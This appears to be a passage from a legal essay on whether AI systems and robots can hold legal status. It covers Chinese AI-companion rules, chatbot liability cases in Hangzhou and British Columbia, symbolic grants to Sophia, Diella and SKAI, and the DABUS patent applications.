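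A Japanese lawsuit about wild animals is a better test of whether animism makes courts more willing to recognise nonhuman persons. In 1995 environmentalists tried to stop golf courses on the island of Amami Ōshima by suing in the name of a rare rabbit and three other species. The court in Kagoshima wouldn't accept animals as plaintiffs, and in 2001 it also dismissed the human plaintiffs' claims for lack of standing. If animist belief influenced Japanese judges in this way, a living animal should have had a better chance than a machine. Spiritual beliefs can shape the law of persons, as they did with New Zealand's Whanganui River, but that change came through a settlement won by Māori negotiators and enacted by parliament, not through a court ruling.

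Industrial policy explains the Japanese and Korean texts better. They were written to promote robot sales, and describing robots as friends and partners helps make a new product acceptable.

### China's rules on human-like AI

China's government also promotes robots, but its rules treat emotional attachment to a machine as a risk. The earliest of the main texts, the Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence, is more general. An expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology published it in September 2021 as soft law for those who manage, develop, supply or use AI. Under the norms, people must be free to refuse an AI service and to stop an AI system at any time, and humans are ultimately responsible. The European Parliament had taken much the same position on responsibility a year earlier.

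Binding rules on AI companions followed on 15 July 2026. The law firm City-Yuwa has published a full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The measures apply to services that imitate a human's personality, way of thinking and style of communication to offer the public continuing emotional interaction. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, describes them as the first Chinese rules to focus mainly on manipulation through human-like behaviour.

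Article 18 requires providers to tell users that they are dealing with AI and not a natural person, and to remind them to watch their time after every two hours of continuous use. Providers may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors. When a user wants to leave, the provider must end the service promptly and may not keep the user there with further conversation.

All of these duties fall on companies, according to the article-by-article account in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). App stores must check that companion apps have undergone their safety assessments, and providers can be fined up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if a violation harms someone's life or health. Providers must also warn users before shutting down a companion service. The measures contain no rule about deleting a companion, though someone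 who believed that the companion itself mattered might want one.

China's rules for robots are less advanced. On 30 November 2026, its science ministry issued ethical guidelines for researching and developing intelligent robots. According to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026), robots should carry clear markers and must not hide their non-human nature, and developers should follow a "principle of human primacy" that lets people suspend or stop a robot.

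Two days later the industry ministry proposed a mandatory national standard on the ethical design of humanoid robots. The standard doesn't bind anyone yet. 周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, report that the plan to draw it up is open for public comment from 3 to 9 December. Robots would have to identify themselves as robots whenever they are switched on. Users would have to confirm intimate physical contact in advance and could turn off the robot's emotional mode with one click. According to Stan (2026), in *Humanoid robot ethics standard*, the ministry argues that "the distortion of human-robot emotional bonds" threatens dignity. The standard would also forbid robots to encourage emotional dependence, whereas under the Korean draft of 2007 users were expected to respect robots as friends.

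The proposed standard's rule for scrapping a robot concerns the permanent erasure of the data inside. The Korean ministry had once planned ethical standards for destroying robots, which could have raised the question of whether destruction harms the robot itself.

Chinese humanoid robots are also getting identity numbers, though these do not give them legal status. Beijing Daily's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) describes a 29-character number, made up of codes for the country, company and model followed by a serial number, and mentions future "ID cards". Like a car's chassis number, the identity number helps investigators find the responsible company. The European Parliament's proposed register of robots would also have linked them to a compensation fund. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards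 for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the industry ministry defined humanoid robots as "intelligent terminals" in a separate draft guideline from August 2026; the ministry evidently regards them as devices.

### A chatbot's promise in Hangzhou

A Chinese court ruled on the legal status of AI in December 2025, in a case about a chatbot that had offered compensation for giving false information. *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (宋 and 吴, 2026) gives the fullest account. On 29 June 2025 a user named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university, and the chatbot described a campus that didn't exist. When Liang objected, it repeated that the campus was real and offered 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if the information was wrong. After Liang showed it the university's admissions information, the chatbot replied that it had been wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet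 Court. He did, seeking 9,999 yuan from the developer.

The court first had to decide whether anyone had made a promise. In Chinese law, a promise requires a declaration of intent, a statement by which someone means to bind themselves. Under the Civil Code, only natural persons, legal persons and unincorporated organisations can make one. The court held that AI cannot, because it "does not possess civil subject status" (translation from Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*).

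The developer hadn't made the promise either. The court reasoned that something without civil status can't be a company's agent, representative or messenger. It added that the developer had not used the chatbot to convey an offer of compensation and had never indicated that it would be bound by the chatbot's output. Given common attitudes and business practice, Liang also could not reasonably rely on a randomly generated promise.

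The court's point about agents and messengers does little by itself to show that the company was not bound, since a vending machine has no civil status either and its owner is still bound by the sales it makes. The court's other reasons are stronger because they concern what the company did and what a user could reasonably believe. They also complicate Kurki's account of AI contracts, on which an operator is most likely bound if the law treats the system as a mere tool. The Hangzhou court found that the system was not a person, but it did not hold the company to the system's promise.

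Liang also claimed damages for the false information. The court classed the chatbot as a service, not a product, so he had to prove that the developer was at fault. It reasoned in part that a general chatbot has no specific use against which to test its quality, that developers can't sufficiently foresee or control its answers, and that liability without fault could hold back the industry. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, by contrast, treats software as a product.

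The court held that the developer still had a duty of care, with three parts. Developers have a strict duty to keep out content that the law prohibits. They must warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, with a specific warning where important interests are at stake. They must also use industry-standard technical measures to make answers more reliable, such as having the system look up documents before it replies. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, said that a developer is at fault as soon as its system produces prohibited content, but only has to take reasonable steps to make other answers accurate.

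The developer had displayed warnings and used the usual measures, so the court found no fault. Liang hadn't proved a loss, and the court didn't think the invented campus had affected his decision about where to apply. It dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed.

CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), an analysis by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, adds that the court expected more of services that deal with health care, psychological counselling or emotional companionship. According to the analysis, it is an open question what a developer would owe a child or a vulnerable adult whom a chatbot had actually harmed. The decision carries less weight than a leading case would in England or the United States, because Chinese courts' rulings do not generally bind other courts there.

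### Air Canada's chatbot

The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which decides small claims, had dealt with a similar dispute in February 2024. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date on the ticket. Moffatt bought two flights for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars. The airline refused the refund because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

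Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, tribunal member Rivers (2024) called this "a remarkable submission" because in effect it made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". That was Rivers's reading of an argument Air Canada had not explained, though news reports often present it as the airline's own theory of AI personhood. Taken literally, the argument would also have freed the airline from liability for information from its human staff.

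Rivers held that the chatbot was just a part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for all of it. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, and with interest and fees the airline had to pay $812.02.

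Both decisions refused to treat a chatbot as answerable for itself, but Moffatt won and Liang lost, mainly because the facts differed. Moffatt had spent money because of the chatbot's answer and could show how much, while Liang could show no loss. Air Canada's chatbot was also describing the airline's own fares, which a customer would expect the airline to get right. Liang had asked a general chatbot about a university unconnected with its developer, and the money the chatbot offered had nothing to do with any service the developer sold.

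A Chinese airline that tried Air Canada's defence could therefore still lose under the Hangzhou reasoning. It would have put the chatbot on its website to tell customers about its own terms, and a customer would have good reason to rely on the answer. Rivers didn't expect Moffatt to check the chatbot's answer, whereas Xiao Wan, a presiding judge at the Hangzhou court, said the public should verify what chatbots produce and never simply trust it.

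Companies still use the defence. DLA Piper (2026) reports that it has since come up in a German case. It also reports that California passed a law in 2025, AB 316, under which a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

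## Citizenship, residence and public office given to machines

Governments have given a few machines a status of their own, at least on paper, which Air Canada's chatbot never had. Saudi Arabia called a robot a citizen, two Japanese local authorities put machines on their registers, Albania has a virtual minister, and an AI system sits on the board of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund. These grants sound bolder than anything the European Parliament considered in 2017. How much each one means in practice depends on the legal act behind it, the rights that came with it, and whether anyone could enforce them.

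### Sophia's Saudi citizenship

Sophia is a humanoid robot that can hold a simple conversation. Hanson Robotics, a Hong Kong company, first switched it on in February 2016. On 25 October 2017 the company took the robot to an investment conference in Riyadh. The Saudi culture and information ministry issued a press release saying that Sophia was now a citizen, and an interviewer announced it on stage. David Hanson, the company's founder, later said the news had surprised him.

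Sophia probably never legally became a citizen. The press release seems to be the only official act, and a ministry can't amend a statute by press release. The nationality law requires a foreign applicant to have lived in the kingdom for ten years, and Sophia was twenty months old. The king could have made an exception, but no royal decree naming Sophia has come to light, and there is no sign that the law was changed.

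Commentators asked whether Sophia could now vote or marry, and whether switching it off would be murder, but nothing in the announcement answered these questions. Ownership is an easier test, because immunity from being anyone's property is one of the incidents of legal personhood in Kurki's bundle theory. Hanson Robotics owned Sophia both before and after the conference. Saudi citizenship gave Sophia no claim to the money when an artwork made with the robot sold for $688,888 in 2021. Nobody has identified a right or duty that Sophia received, so even the Orthodox View, which requires only one, doesn't support the claim, still made in many accounts, that Sophia was the first robot to receive legal personhood.

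The announcement angered many Saudis. Sophia had appeared on stage without a headscarf or a male guardian. In 2017 Saudi women needed a guardian's permission to marry or travel abroad and could not yet legally drive, and their children with foreign husbands did not automatically become Saudi. Migrant workers generally needed their employer's consent to change jobs or leave the country, and few could hope for citizenship.

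The critics were right about the hypocrisy. Some also complained that the robot had more rights than women, but that takes the press release too literally. The guardianship rules didn't apply to Sophia because it was an object, like a car. Hanson said that Sophia would use its citizenship to speak up for Saudi women, but his company would have been running any such campaign.

### A seal and a schoolboy on Japanese registers

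A Japanese city had done something similar seven years earlier. Paro is a furry robot seal that the engineer Takanori Shibata developed to comfort patients, including people with dementia. In November 2010 the mayor of Nanto, in Toyama prefecture, gave Paro a *koseki*, or family register, that named Shibata as the robot's father. A real *koseki* records births, marriages and deaths, and proves Japanese nationality. Foreign residents can't have one of their own, even if their families have lived in Japan for generations. The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson has criticised this kind of contrast.

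In November 2017, less than two weeks after the Riyadh conference, the Tokyo ward of Shibuya gave a residence certificate to Shibuya Mirai, a chatbot with the character of a seven-year-old boy. Mirai chatted with people on the messaging app Line, and the ward hoped it would bring residents closer to their local government. Local authorities have to find a primary school place for a seven-year-old Japanese boy who joins the residents' register, but nobody looked for one for Mirai.

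Certificates like Mirai's are an established form of publicity in Japan. In 2003 the city of Niiza gave one to Astro Boy, a cartoon robot, and a ward of Yokohama gave one to Tama-chan, a wild seal that had appeared in a local river. Foreign residents protested, some with whiskers painted on their faces, because the seal had received a certificate while the law excluded them from the resident register. Japan began including foreign residents in the register in 2012.

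National statutes, which neither local authority could change, govern both real registers. The certificates gave Paro and Mirai nothing that a court could enforce.

### Doing a job without being a person

Sophia's citizenship and the Japanese certificates are titles. They can be valuable as publicity, but by themselves they don't change what the holder may do or what others owe it. The United Nations Development Programme gave Sophia another title in November 2017, when it named the robot an "Innovation Champion".

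A machine can also have a delegated function, which means that a person or body with legal power lets it do part of the work, and this can seriously affect people. Since 2017, German law has let authorities issue some administrative decisions entirely by automated means. The authority is still legally responsible for making the decision, so anyone who disagrees with it challenges the authority, and the software doesn't need to be a legal person.

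With legal personhood, a machine might own its earnings or owe damages to someone it had harmed. It would also need a representative if it couldn't act for itself, as the Whanganui River has in the office of Te Pou Tupua. None of the grants to machines created such an office. Albania and Kazakhstan promised that their machines would do real work as well as hold a title.

### Albania's virtual minister

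Diella started in early 2025 as an assistant on the Albanian government's online services portal. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) reports that the state's information agency built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a member of his new cabinet. It was to take charge of public procurement, and Rama promised that tenders would become "100% incorruptible", according to DW.

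The legal basis for Diella is one clause in a presidential decree. According to AI World, the clause makes the prime minister responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Diella isn't among the 16 cabinet members whom President Bajram Begaj approved. CP24's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025) reports that Begaj avoided calling the role a ministerial post when journalists asked him whether the arrangement violated the constitution. A BBC article, republished by GhanaWeb as *Albania appoints first-ever AI minister; here's what it seeks to tackle* (2025), called the move symbolic because the constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens.

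Gazmend Bardhi, who leads the opposition Democrats in parliament, called Diella's role unconstitutional. The government responded by playing a video in parliament in which Diella's avatar argued that the constitution is about duties and accountability, not flesh and blood. That is a weak answer because the constitution requires citizenship. But the eligibility objection also has a problem, because the decree gives a responsibility to Rama and doesn't appoint a machine to any post, so it is hard to see which appointment a court would annul.

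According to Albanian Times, the opposition also objected to the responsibility that the decree gave Rama, and this seems the stronger objection. Rama said that decisions on tenders would gradually move from the ministries to Diella. If they do, the prime minister will be responsible for the system that makes them, and a reform that appears to take politicians out of procurement could give one politician more influence over it.

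Diella, Albania's virtual minister, cannot sign a contract in its own name. A public body has to award the tender, and a losing company has to challenge that body's decision. A lawsuit by Anila Bisha, the actor who lent Diella her face and voice, suggests who may be held responsible in other disputes. Bisha says her contract covered only the assistant on the services portal, and in early 2026 she asked the administrative court in Tirana to suspend the virtual minister until it ruled. According to Tirana Times, she sued the Council of Ministers, a state-owned company, the information agency and Prime Minister Edi Rama. She did not sue Diella, which has no money and could not appear in court.

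By Diella's first anniversary as a "minister", the agency that developed it was under investigation for alleged bid-rigging, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The allegation concerns the agency's tenders, not the software's conduct. It is still awkward for Rama's promise, because even software that can't take a bribe depends on the people who build it and choose what information it gets.

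Rama has continued to promote the project, telling the United Nations General Assembly on 25 September 2026 that Diella's purpose was to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable. According to Zëri's *Rama* (2026), he called it an "instrument" of artificial intelligence, which is a more accurate legal description than "minister".

### A vote at Kazakhstan's sovereign fund

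The fund Samruk-Kazyna holds the Kazakh state's stakes in oil, mining, railways and other industries. On 26 September 2025 the government, its only shareholder, put an AI system called SKAI on the board. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) describes SKAI as a "digital independent member" with voting rights, which analyses the fund's rules and the board's decisions since 2008. The system runs on a supercomputer in Kazakhstan.

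The AI's seat on Samruk-Kazyna's board is formally the strongest of these grants, because the shareholder took a decision and the fund notified the stock exchange. But it appears to conflict with Article 54 of Kazakhstan's law *On joint stock companies*, which allows "an individual only" to sit on a board. *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (Ospanov, 2025) reports that the fund relies in its defence on a special law under which the shareholder elects the board. Ospanov, a lawyer at the Kazakh firm Unicase, answers that this clause determines who chooses the directors, not who is eligible. That seems right, because on the fund's reading the government could also elect another company as a director, which ordinary Kazakh company law doesn't allow.

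SKAI also can't sign the absentee ballots that directors sometimes use to vote. If an employee signs for it, a court might treat this as delegation, which the same article forbids. If nobody signs, it is unclear whether SKAI counts towards the quorum.

Ospanov explains that only a shareholder, or a director who missed the meeting or voted against the decision, can challenge a board decision in court. The sole shareholder is the government that appointed SKAI, and the prime minister chairs the board, so a breach might go unchallenged for years. Ospanov still advises investors to get written promises of compensation in case a court annuls a decision that SKAI took part in. SKAI itself could not sue if the chairman ignored its vote, because it has no legal personality.

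So far, SKAI's work looks more like an adviser's. At its first board meeting, SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had grown by 75% in a year, to 721 billion tenge. *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2025) gives this figure and mentions SKAI's right to vote, but does not mention SKAI casting a vote.

Official descriptions of SKAI have also become more modest. The notice to the stock exchange called it an independent director. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, part of its reporting for 2025, lists four independent directors, all human, and describes SKAI only as a member. A 2026 draft listing document for the state railway, available from the Hong Kong exchange HKEX, calls SKAI an additional member "on a pilot basis". International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi investment group, avoided most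 of these difficulties in 2024 by making its AI system a board observer.

On 1 December 2026 President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev ordered a reform of the fund. Kemelova (2026), in *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*, reports that Tokayev complained of ineffective boards and said people had come to associate the fund with bureaucracy and corruption. SKAI, one of eight board members, could hardly have fixed that in fourteen months, but the fund had presented it as a way to improve governance.

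### What the gestures still do

A symbolic title can still change what people believe about AI. Ben Goertzel, formerly chief scientist at Hanson Robotics, conceded that it was "not ideal" for people to think Sophia had human-level intelligence. He also saw a benefit, because a smiling robot face made audiences feel that such intelligence might be near.

Claims about AI candidates have caused similar confusion. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* describes a 2017 petition to put Alisa, a virtual assistant from the Russian technology company Yandex, on the presidential ballot. The organiser's website claimed that an AI was running, but there is no indication that he even tried to register it as a candidate.

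Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* cites robot chief executives and AI candidates among the reasons for a bill that would exclude AI from the legal definition of a person. The candidate in its Wyoming example was actually a man, Victor Miller, who ran for mayor of Cheyenne in 2024 and promised to let a chatbot make the decisions.

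A law against AI personhood would probably not have stopped Miller, because he would have held the office himself and delegated the work to an AI. It also would not stop a company from calling a robot its chief executive while humans sign the contracts. Lawmakers who object to those arrangements would instead need rules on who may hold an office and how much of the work they may hand to a machine.

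## One AI inventor before many patent offices: the DABUS applications

Patent law already has a rule about who can be an inventor, and Stephen Thaler, an American AI developer, has spent eight years testing it. In October and November 2018 he filed two patent applications in the United Kingdom, on forms stating that he was not an inventor, according to a press summary of the UK Supreme Court's *Thaler (Appellant) v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks (Respondent)* (2023). He instead named DABUS (Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience), an AI system he had built and owned.

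One invention is a food or drink container with a fractal wall, whose pits and bulges make the container easier to grip and let several lock together. The other is a signal light that pulses about four times a second in a pattern meant to stand out from competing lights. Thaler combined the two in an international application in 2019 and eventually filed in 18 jurisdictions, according to The Artificial Inventor Project, which presents his side of the case.

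The DABUS applications are about as close to a controlled experiment as comparative law gets, because the inventions, the applicant and the named inventor stayed the same while the law varied. The comparison is imperfect because Thaler offered different fallback requests in different countries, and several courts accepted his description of DABUS without testing it.

Thaler conceded that DABUS had no rights, and he never asked for it to be made a legal person. He claimed the patents for himself as the machine's owner. The courts therefore had to decide whether he could derive a right to a patent from a machine that cannot own property.

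### Why a patent needs an inventor

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, normally for up to 20 years from filing. In return, the owner must publish how the invention works. The inventor wasn't always central to this bargain. The English crown once granted monopolies on goods such as salt and vinegar, often to court favourites. In 1623 Parliament banned such grants but kept an exception for the "true and first inventor" of a new manufacture. WIPO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Inventorship (Update of SCP/35/7)* (2025), a survey from the UN's intellectual property agency, describes this as the moment attention moved from the monarch to the person who had the idea.

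Ownership of an invention starts with the inventor. Under the European Patent Convention, the treaty that created the European Patent Office (EPO), the right to a patent belongs to the inventor or the inventor's successor in title, such as an employer or an heir. A drug company that patents a chemist's discovery can trace its right to the chemist, usually through an employment contract.

Naming the inventor also gives credit. Switzerland included its naming rule in its 1954 patent law partly for employees, who often lose the patent to their employer but still want recognition.

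Thaler had no employment contract with DABUS, so he needed another basis for claiming ownership. He relied on accession, the rule that the owner of a thing also owns what it produces, such as a cow's calf or a tree's fruit. *CAFC Confirms Inventors Must be Human Beings Under the Patent Act* (2022) reports that in the United States he also filed a document transferring DABUS's rights as inventor to himself. That document is hard to reconcile with his concession that DABUS had no rights to transfer.

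### The rulings

The main decisions are these:

| Date | Body | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | South African patent office | Patent granted with DABUS as inventor | Application passed a check of formalities; no substantive examination |
| July 2021 | Federal Court of Australia, single judge | DABUS accepted | Nothing in the Act excludes a non-human inventor, and patents for AI inventions serve its purpose |
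| December 2021 | EPO Legal Board of Appeal | DABUS refused | An inventor must have legal capacity |
| April 2022 | Federal Court of Australia, full court | 2021 ruling reversed | The right to a patent must originate with a human |
| August 2022 | US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit | DABUS refused | The Patent Act requires an "individual", meaning a human being |
| December 2023 | UK Supreme Court | DABUS refused | An inventor must be a natural person, and owning DABUS gave Thaler no right to its inventions |
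| May 2024 | Seoul High Court | DABUS refused | Korean law requires a human inventor |
| June 2024 | German Federal Court of Justice | DABUS refused, Thaler accepted | Only a human can be the inventor, but the form may mention the AI |
| January 2025 | Japan's Intellectual Property High Court | DABUS refused | The Patent Act covers only inventions by natural persons |
| June 2025 | Swiss Federal Administrative Court | DABUS refused, Thaler accepted | Thaler had contributed enough to count as the inventor |
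| September 2025 | High Court of England and Wales | Thaler refused | His own statements contradicted his claim to be the inventor |
| February 2026 | EPO Technical Board of Appeal | Thaler refused | It was unclear whom he was naming |
| April 2026 | Indian patent office | DABUS refused | An inventor must be able to hold and transfer rights; the container was also obvious |

Saudi Arabia, which had announced Sophia's citizenship in 2017, found that Thaler's DABUS application met its formal requirements but later rejected it. Israel and Taiwan have also issued final refusals. As of March 2026, Thaler had appeals pending in South Korea, Canada, Brazil, China and New Zealand, and Singapore had not yet examined his application.

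Neither Germany nor Switzerland has accepted DABUS as an inventor, although the Artificial Inventor Project lists both as successes alongside South Africa. The German right it lists is a utility model, which expires sooner than a patent and which the office registers without checking whether the invention is new. The Swiss court only ordered the patent office to resume its examination with Thaler as inventor.

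### What the statutes say

The American case was the most straightforward. Justia's *Thaler v. Vidal, No. 21-2347 (Fed. Cir. 2022)* (2022) summarises the holding: the Patent Act requires an inventor to be a natural person. The Act defines an inventor as an "individual", and the court gave that word its ordinary meaning. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2023. (It also declined to hear Thaler's separate copyright case, as Holland & Knight (2026) reports.)

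The British statute defines the inventor as the "actual deviser of the invention". IPwars' *UKSC rejects Thaler and DABUS* (2023) explains that Lord Kitchin, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, read this definition with the rest of the Act and concluded that only a natural person can be an inventor.

Swiss law was less explicit, requiring only that the applicant name "the inventor". In *B-2532/2024* (2025), the Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) therefore looked for other evidence of whether an inventor had to be human. The applicant has to give the inventor's surname, first name and place of residence, and an inventor who doesn't want to appear in the register has to sign a waiver. The German text of the law had once referred to the "person of the inventor". Parliament dropped "person" in 1976, but the court found no sign that it had meant to allow non-human inventors.

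These statutes differ considerably, yet the courts reached the same answer about DABUS. According to the Artificial Inventor Project, Israel doesn't require an application to disclose an inventor, but it refused too. The wording of the statutes alone probably doesn't explain the refusals.

### A machine has nothing to pass on

In the European Patent Office's *T 0528/25* (2026), the board repeated its 2021 position that an inventor must have legal capacity, because the European Patent Convention gives the inventor the right to the patent. The Indian patent office reasoned similarly in April 2026, holding that owning an AI system, its source code or its hardware does not make anyone an inventor, according to IP Helpdesk's *India’s Patent Office Rejects AI as Inventor in Landmark DABUS Decision* (2026).

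The UK Supreme Court rejected the argument that the owner of an AI owns its inventions just as the owner of a cow owns the calf. The doctrine of accession applies when one piece of tangible property produces another, and an invention is intangible. The distinction has a practical basis. Any number of people can use the same idea at once, which isn't true of a calf, so the law has to decide separately whether anybody should control the idea.

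When the English Court of Appeal ruled against Thaler in 2021, Lord Justice Birss dissented. Slaughter and May's *Court of Appeal decides on whether DABUS is a patent inventor* reports Birss's view that Thaler had done enough by honestly stating who he believed the inventor was and why he thought he was entitled to the patent. In Birss's view, the patent office had no duty to investigate whether Thaler was right. Thaler could therefore have received a patent even though a machine had created the invention, and anyone with a better claim could have challenged him later.

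American patent law once had the same gap for a human inventor. In 1858 the US Attorney General advised that a cotton scraper invented by an enslaved man named Ned could not be patented, because Ned could not hold a patent and the planter who owned him was not the inventor. The Confederacy's patent law of 1861 closed the gap by giving such patents to slaveholders. No wrong to DABUS comparable to the wrong done to Ned has been established, but a legislature that wanted to reward the owners of inventive machines could use the same legal mechanism, giving them the patents by statute without making the machines legal persons.

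### The argument that won for nine months

Justice Beach of the Federal Court of Australia accepted DABUS as an inventor in July 2021. He treated "inventor" as an agent noun, like "dishwasher", which can describe either a person or a thing. He also gave weight to patent law's purpose of encouraging innovation, and thought that Thaler, as the owner of DABUS, had the clearest claim to its output.

The Artificial Inventor Project makes a serious policy case for patenting AI-generated inventions. It argues that without patents, companies would keep these inventions secret or not develop them at all. Its best example is medicine, where most of the cost of a new drug comes from clinical testing rather than the initial discovery. A company has much less reason to pay for trials of a compound that competitors can copy, whether a person or an AI found it.

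Five judges reversed the decision in April 2022. They held that Australian law had always traced the right to a patent back to a human inventor, and that any change was a matter for parliament. In November, Australia's High Court refused to hear a further appeal. The case was also poorly suited to deciding the principle, because both sides had argued it on the assumption that DABUS was the inventor. The British judges were more willing to accept that kind of assumption, and thought their patent office was right to accept Thaler's account.

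The UK Supreme Court also did not address the policy question of whether inventions by autonomous machines should be patentable. NIPC Law's *The Supreme Court's Judgment in DABUS* (2023) quotes Lord Kitchin's statement that the appeal was not about that question. His judgment therefore isn't evidence against the drug example.

But the drug example supports patents for inventions made with AI, and a company can get those by naming a human as the inventor. To justify naming the machine, Thaler needs his other argument, that it would be unfair to human inventors if people took credit for inventive work they hadn't done.

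### The German compromise

Germany's Federal Court of Justice tried to accommodate that concern. Thaler had put four requests to the German courts, in order of preference. The first was to name DABUS as the inventor, care of himself, and the second was to name nobody. The third was to name himself and add a note to the patent's description saying that DABUS had created the invention. The fourth was to enter his own name on the inventor form, followed by the words "which prompted the artificial intelligence DABUS to generate the invention" (in the English translation).

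The court accepted only the last of these. The Federal Court of Justice's *X ZB 5/22* (2024) explains that the note in the description would have left it unclear whether DABUS was a tool or the real inventor. The words on the form presented DABUS as a means Thaler had used. Those words had no legal effect, so they were no reason to reject the application.

The court could accept Thaler as the inventor because a person qualifies if their contribution significantly influenced the overall success, even if the AI made the main contribution. The judges didn't settle what kind of contribution is enough, which might be building or owning the system, choosing its training data, starting the search, or picking the best of several results. They thought they could leave this open because, according to the scientific evidence they cited, no system searches for technical solutions without any human preparation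 or influence.

This makes it almost certain that there will be a person to name as inventor. WIPO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Inventorship (Update of SCP/37/5)* (2026) likewise treats invention by AI alone as theoretical, but it defines the case so strictly that it excludes any invention for which a human started the machine. The harder cases are those in which a person starts the machine and does very little else.

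The Swiss court went further than the German one and decided that Thaler himself had done enough to count as an inventor. He had helped to supply the data and train DABUS, and he had passed its output on to his lawyers. From this the judges inferred that he had recognised the output as a patentable invention, which many legal scholars regard as the decisive step. Thaler, however, had credited DABUS with that step in his statement to the EPO.

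Because he got only his third choice, the court calculated that he had won one sixth of the case and charged him 3,500 of the 4,200 francs in court costs.

### The same words at the EPO

Thaler then tried the German wording at the EPO, where it failed in February 2026, partly because the two offices use different forms. The EPO's form is for applicants who are not the inventor, or not the only one, so adding a sentence about DABUS left it unclear whether the machine was a second inventor. The German form also covers applicants who are the inventor, and Thaler had stated on it that the inventor and applicant were the same person.

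His other EPO requests had a more basic problem. Thaler named himself on the form, but in one version he attached a statement that he was "not an inventor under traditional criteria". The High Court in London had rejected a similar combination five months earlier. According to Mishcon de Reya, the UK Supreme Court had indicated that the outcome might have been different if Thaler had named himself from the start. But when he did so in a later application, he still insisted that DABUS had made the invention.

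Shortly before the EPO hearing, Thaler filed a form with only his own name on it. The board thought this version appeared to solve the problem but refused to consider it because it came too late. During the earlier proceedings, the examiners had twice invited him to file another request, and he had declined. He has since filed another divisional application (one split off from an earlier application), according to Just Patent Law (2026).

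Thaler said he included the explanations because falsely claiming to be an inventor is a crime in some countries. His concern was reasonable, and the result is uncomfortable for the EPO, which doesn't check whether the named inventor made the invention. An applicant who names a human and doesn't mention AI will pass, while one who describes the machine's role too candidly may not. CMS's *DABUS at the European Patent Office* advises applicants to name a human and attach no commentary that contradicts that designation.

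### Which human, and how much work

The courts gave similar answers to the question Thaler asked, but they still disagree about how much a human has to do to count as an inventor. American law requires conception, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention, not just wanting a result. In November 2025 the US patent office issued guidance that treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and applies the usual conception test to the people who use it.

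Suppose a researcher gives an AI system a large collection of cancer data and asks for possible treatments. The system proposes a compound, which she recognizes as promising and sends to a patent lawyer. In Switzerland she has a good claim to be the inventor, particularly if she also helped to train the system. She probably has one in Germany too, though the Federal Court of Justice left the details open. In the United States she may not qualify, because she may not have conceived the invention. According to 蕃新聞's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰* (2026), which draws on advice from the law firm Nixon Peabody, she would have to follow such a general prompt with creative selection or testing.

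The same article warns that a single claim without a human inventor might invalidate an entire American patent, including the claims humans did contribute to. The patent office's guidance doesn't bind the courts, and judges have yet to rule on its approach. Many companies may only learn whether their AI-assisted patents are valid when a competitor challenges them.

The Swiss government's advisers saw no need for reform in February 2025 because they took the rapid growth in patent applications for AI-based inventions as evidence that the system was working. The growth does show that applicants can find someone to name as the inventor, but it gives little indication of whether a court would accept that person as the inventor if challenged.

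### What the South African patent was worth

South Africa is the only country that has granted a patent with DABUS as the inventor. Thaler's lawyer Ryan Abbott called the grant a "key step" towards encouraging people to use AI for valuable innovations, according to Managing IP's *DABUS*. The Artificial Inventor Project points out that although South Africa doesn't examine whether an invention is new, it does check formalities, including the inventor's name. But checking that an application names an inventor is different from deciding whether a machine can be one, and the office published no reasoning on that question for other countries to adopt or critics to answer.

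The patent gave Thaler publicity and, in principle, the right to stop others from selling the container or the light in South Africa. There is no public sign that he has enforced it or earned anything from it. A defendant could ask a South African court to revoke it, and the court would then have to consider the questions that the office skipped. Even if the court accepted DABUS as the inventor, it might find the container obvious, as the Indian patent office did in 2026. The British office had found both inventions new and non-obvious in a preliminary examination.

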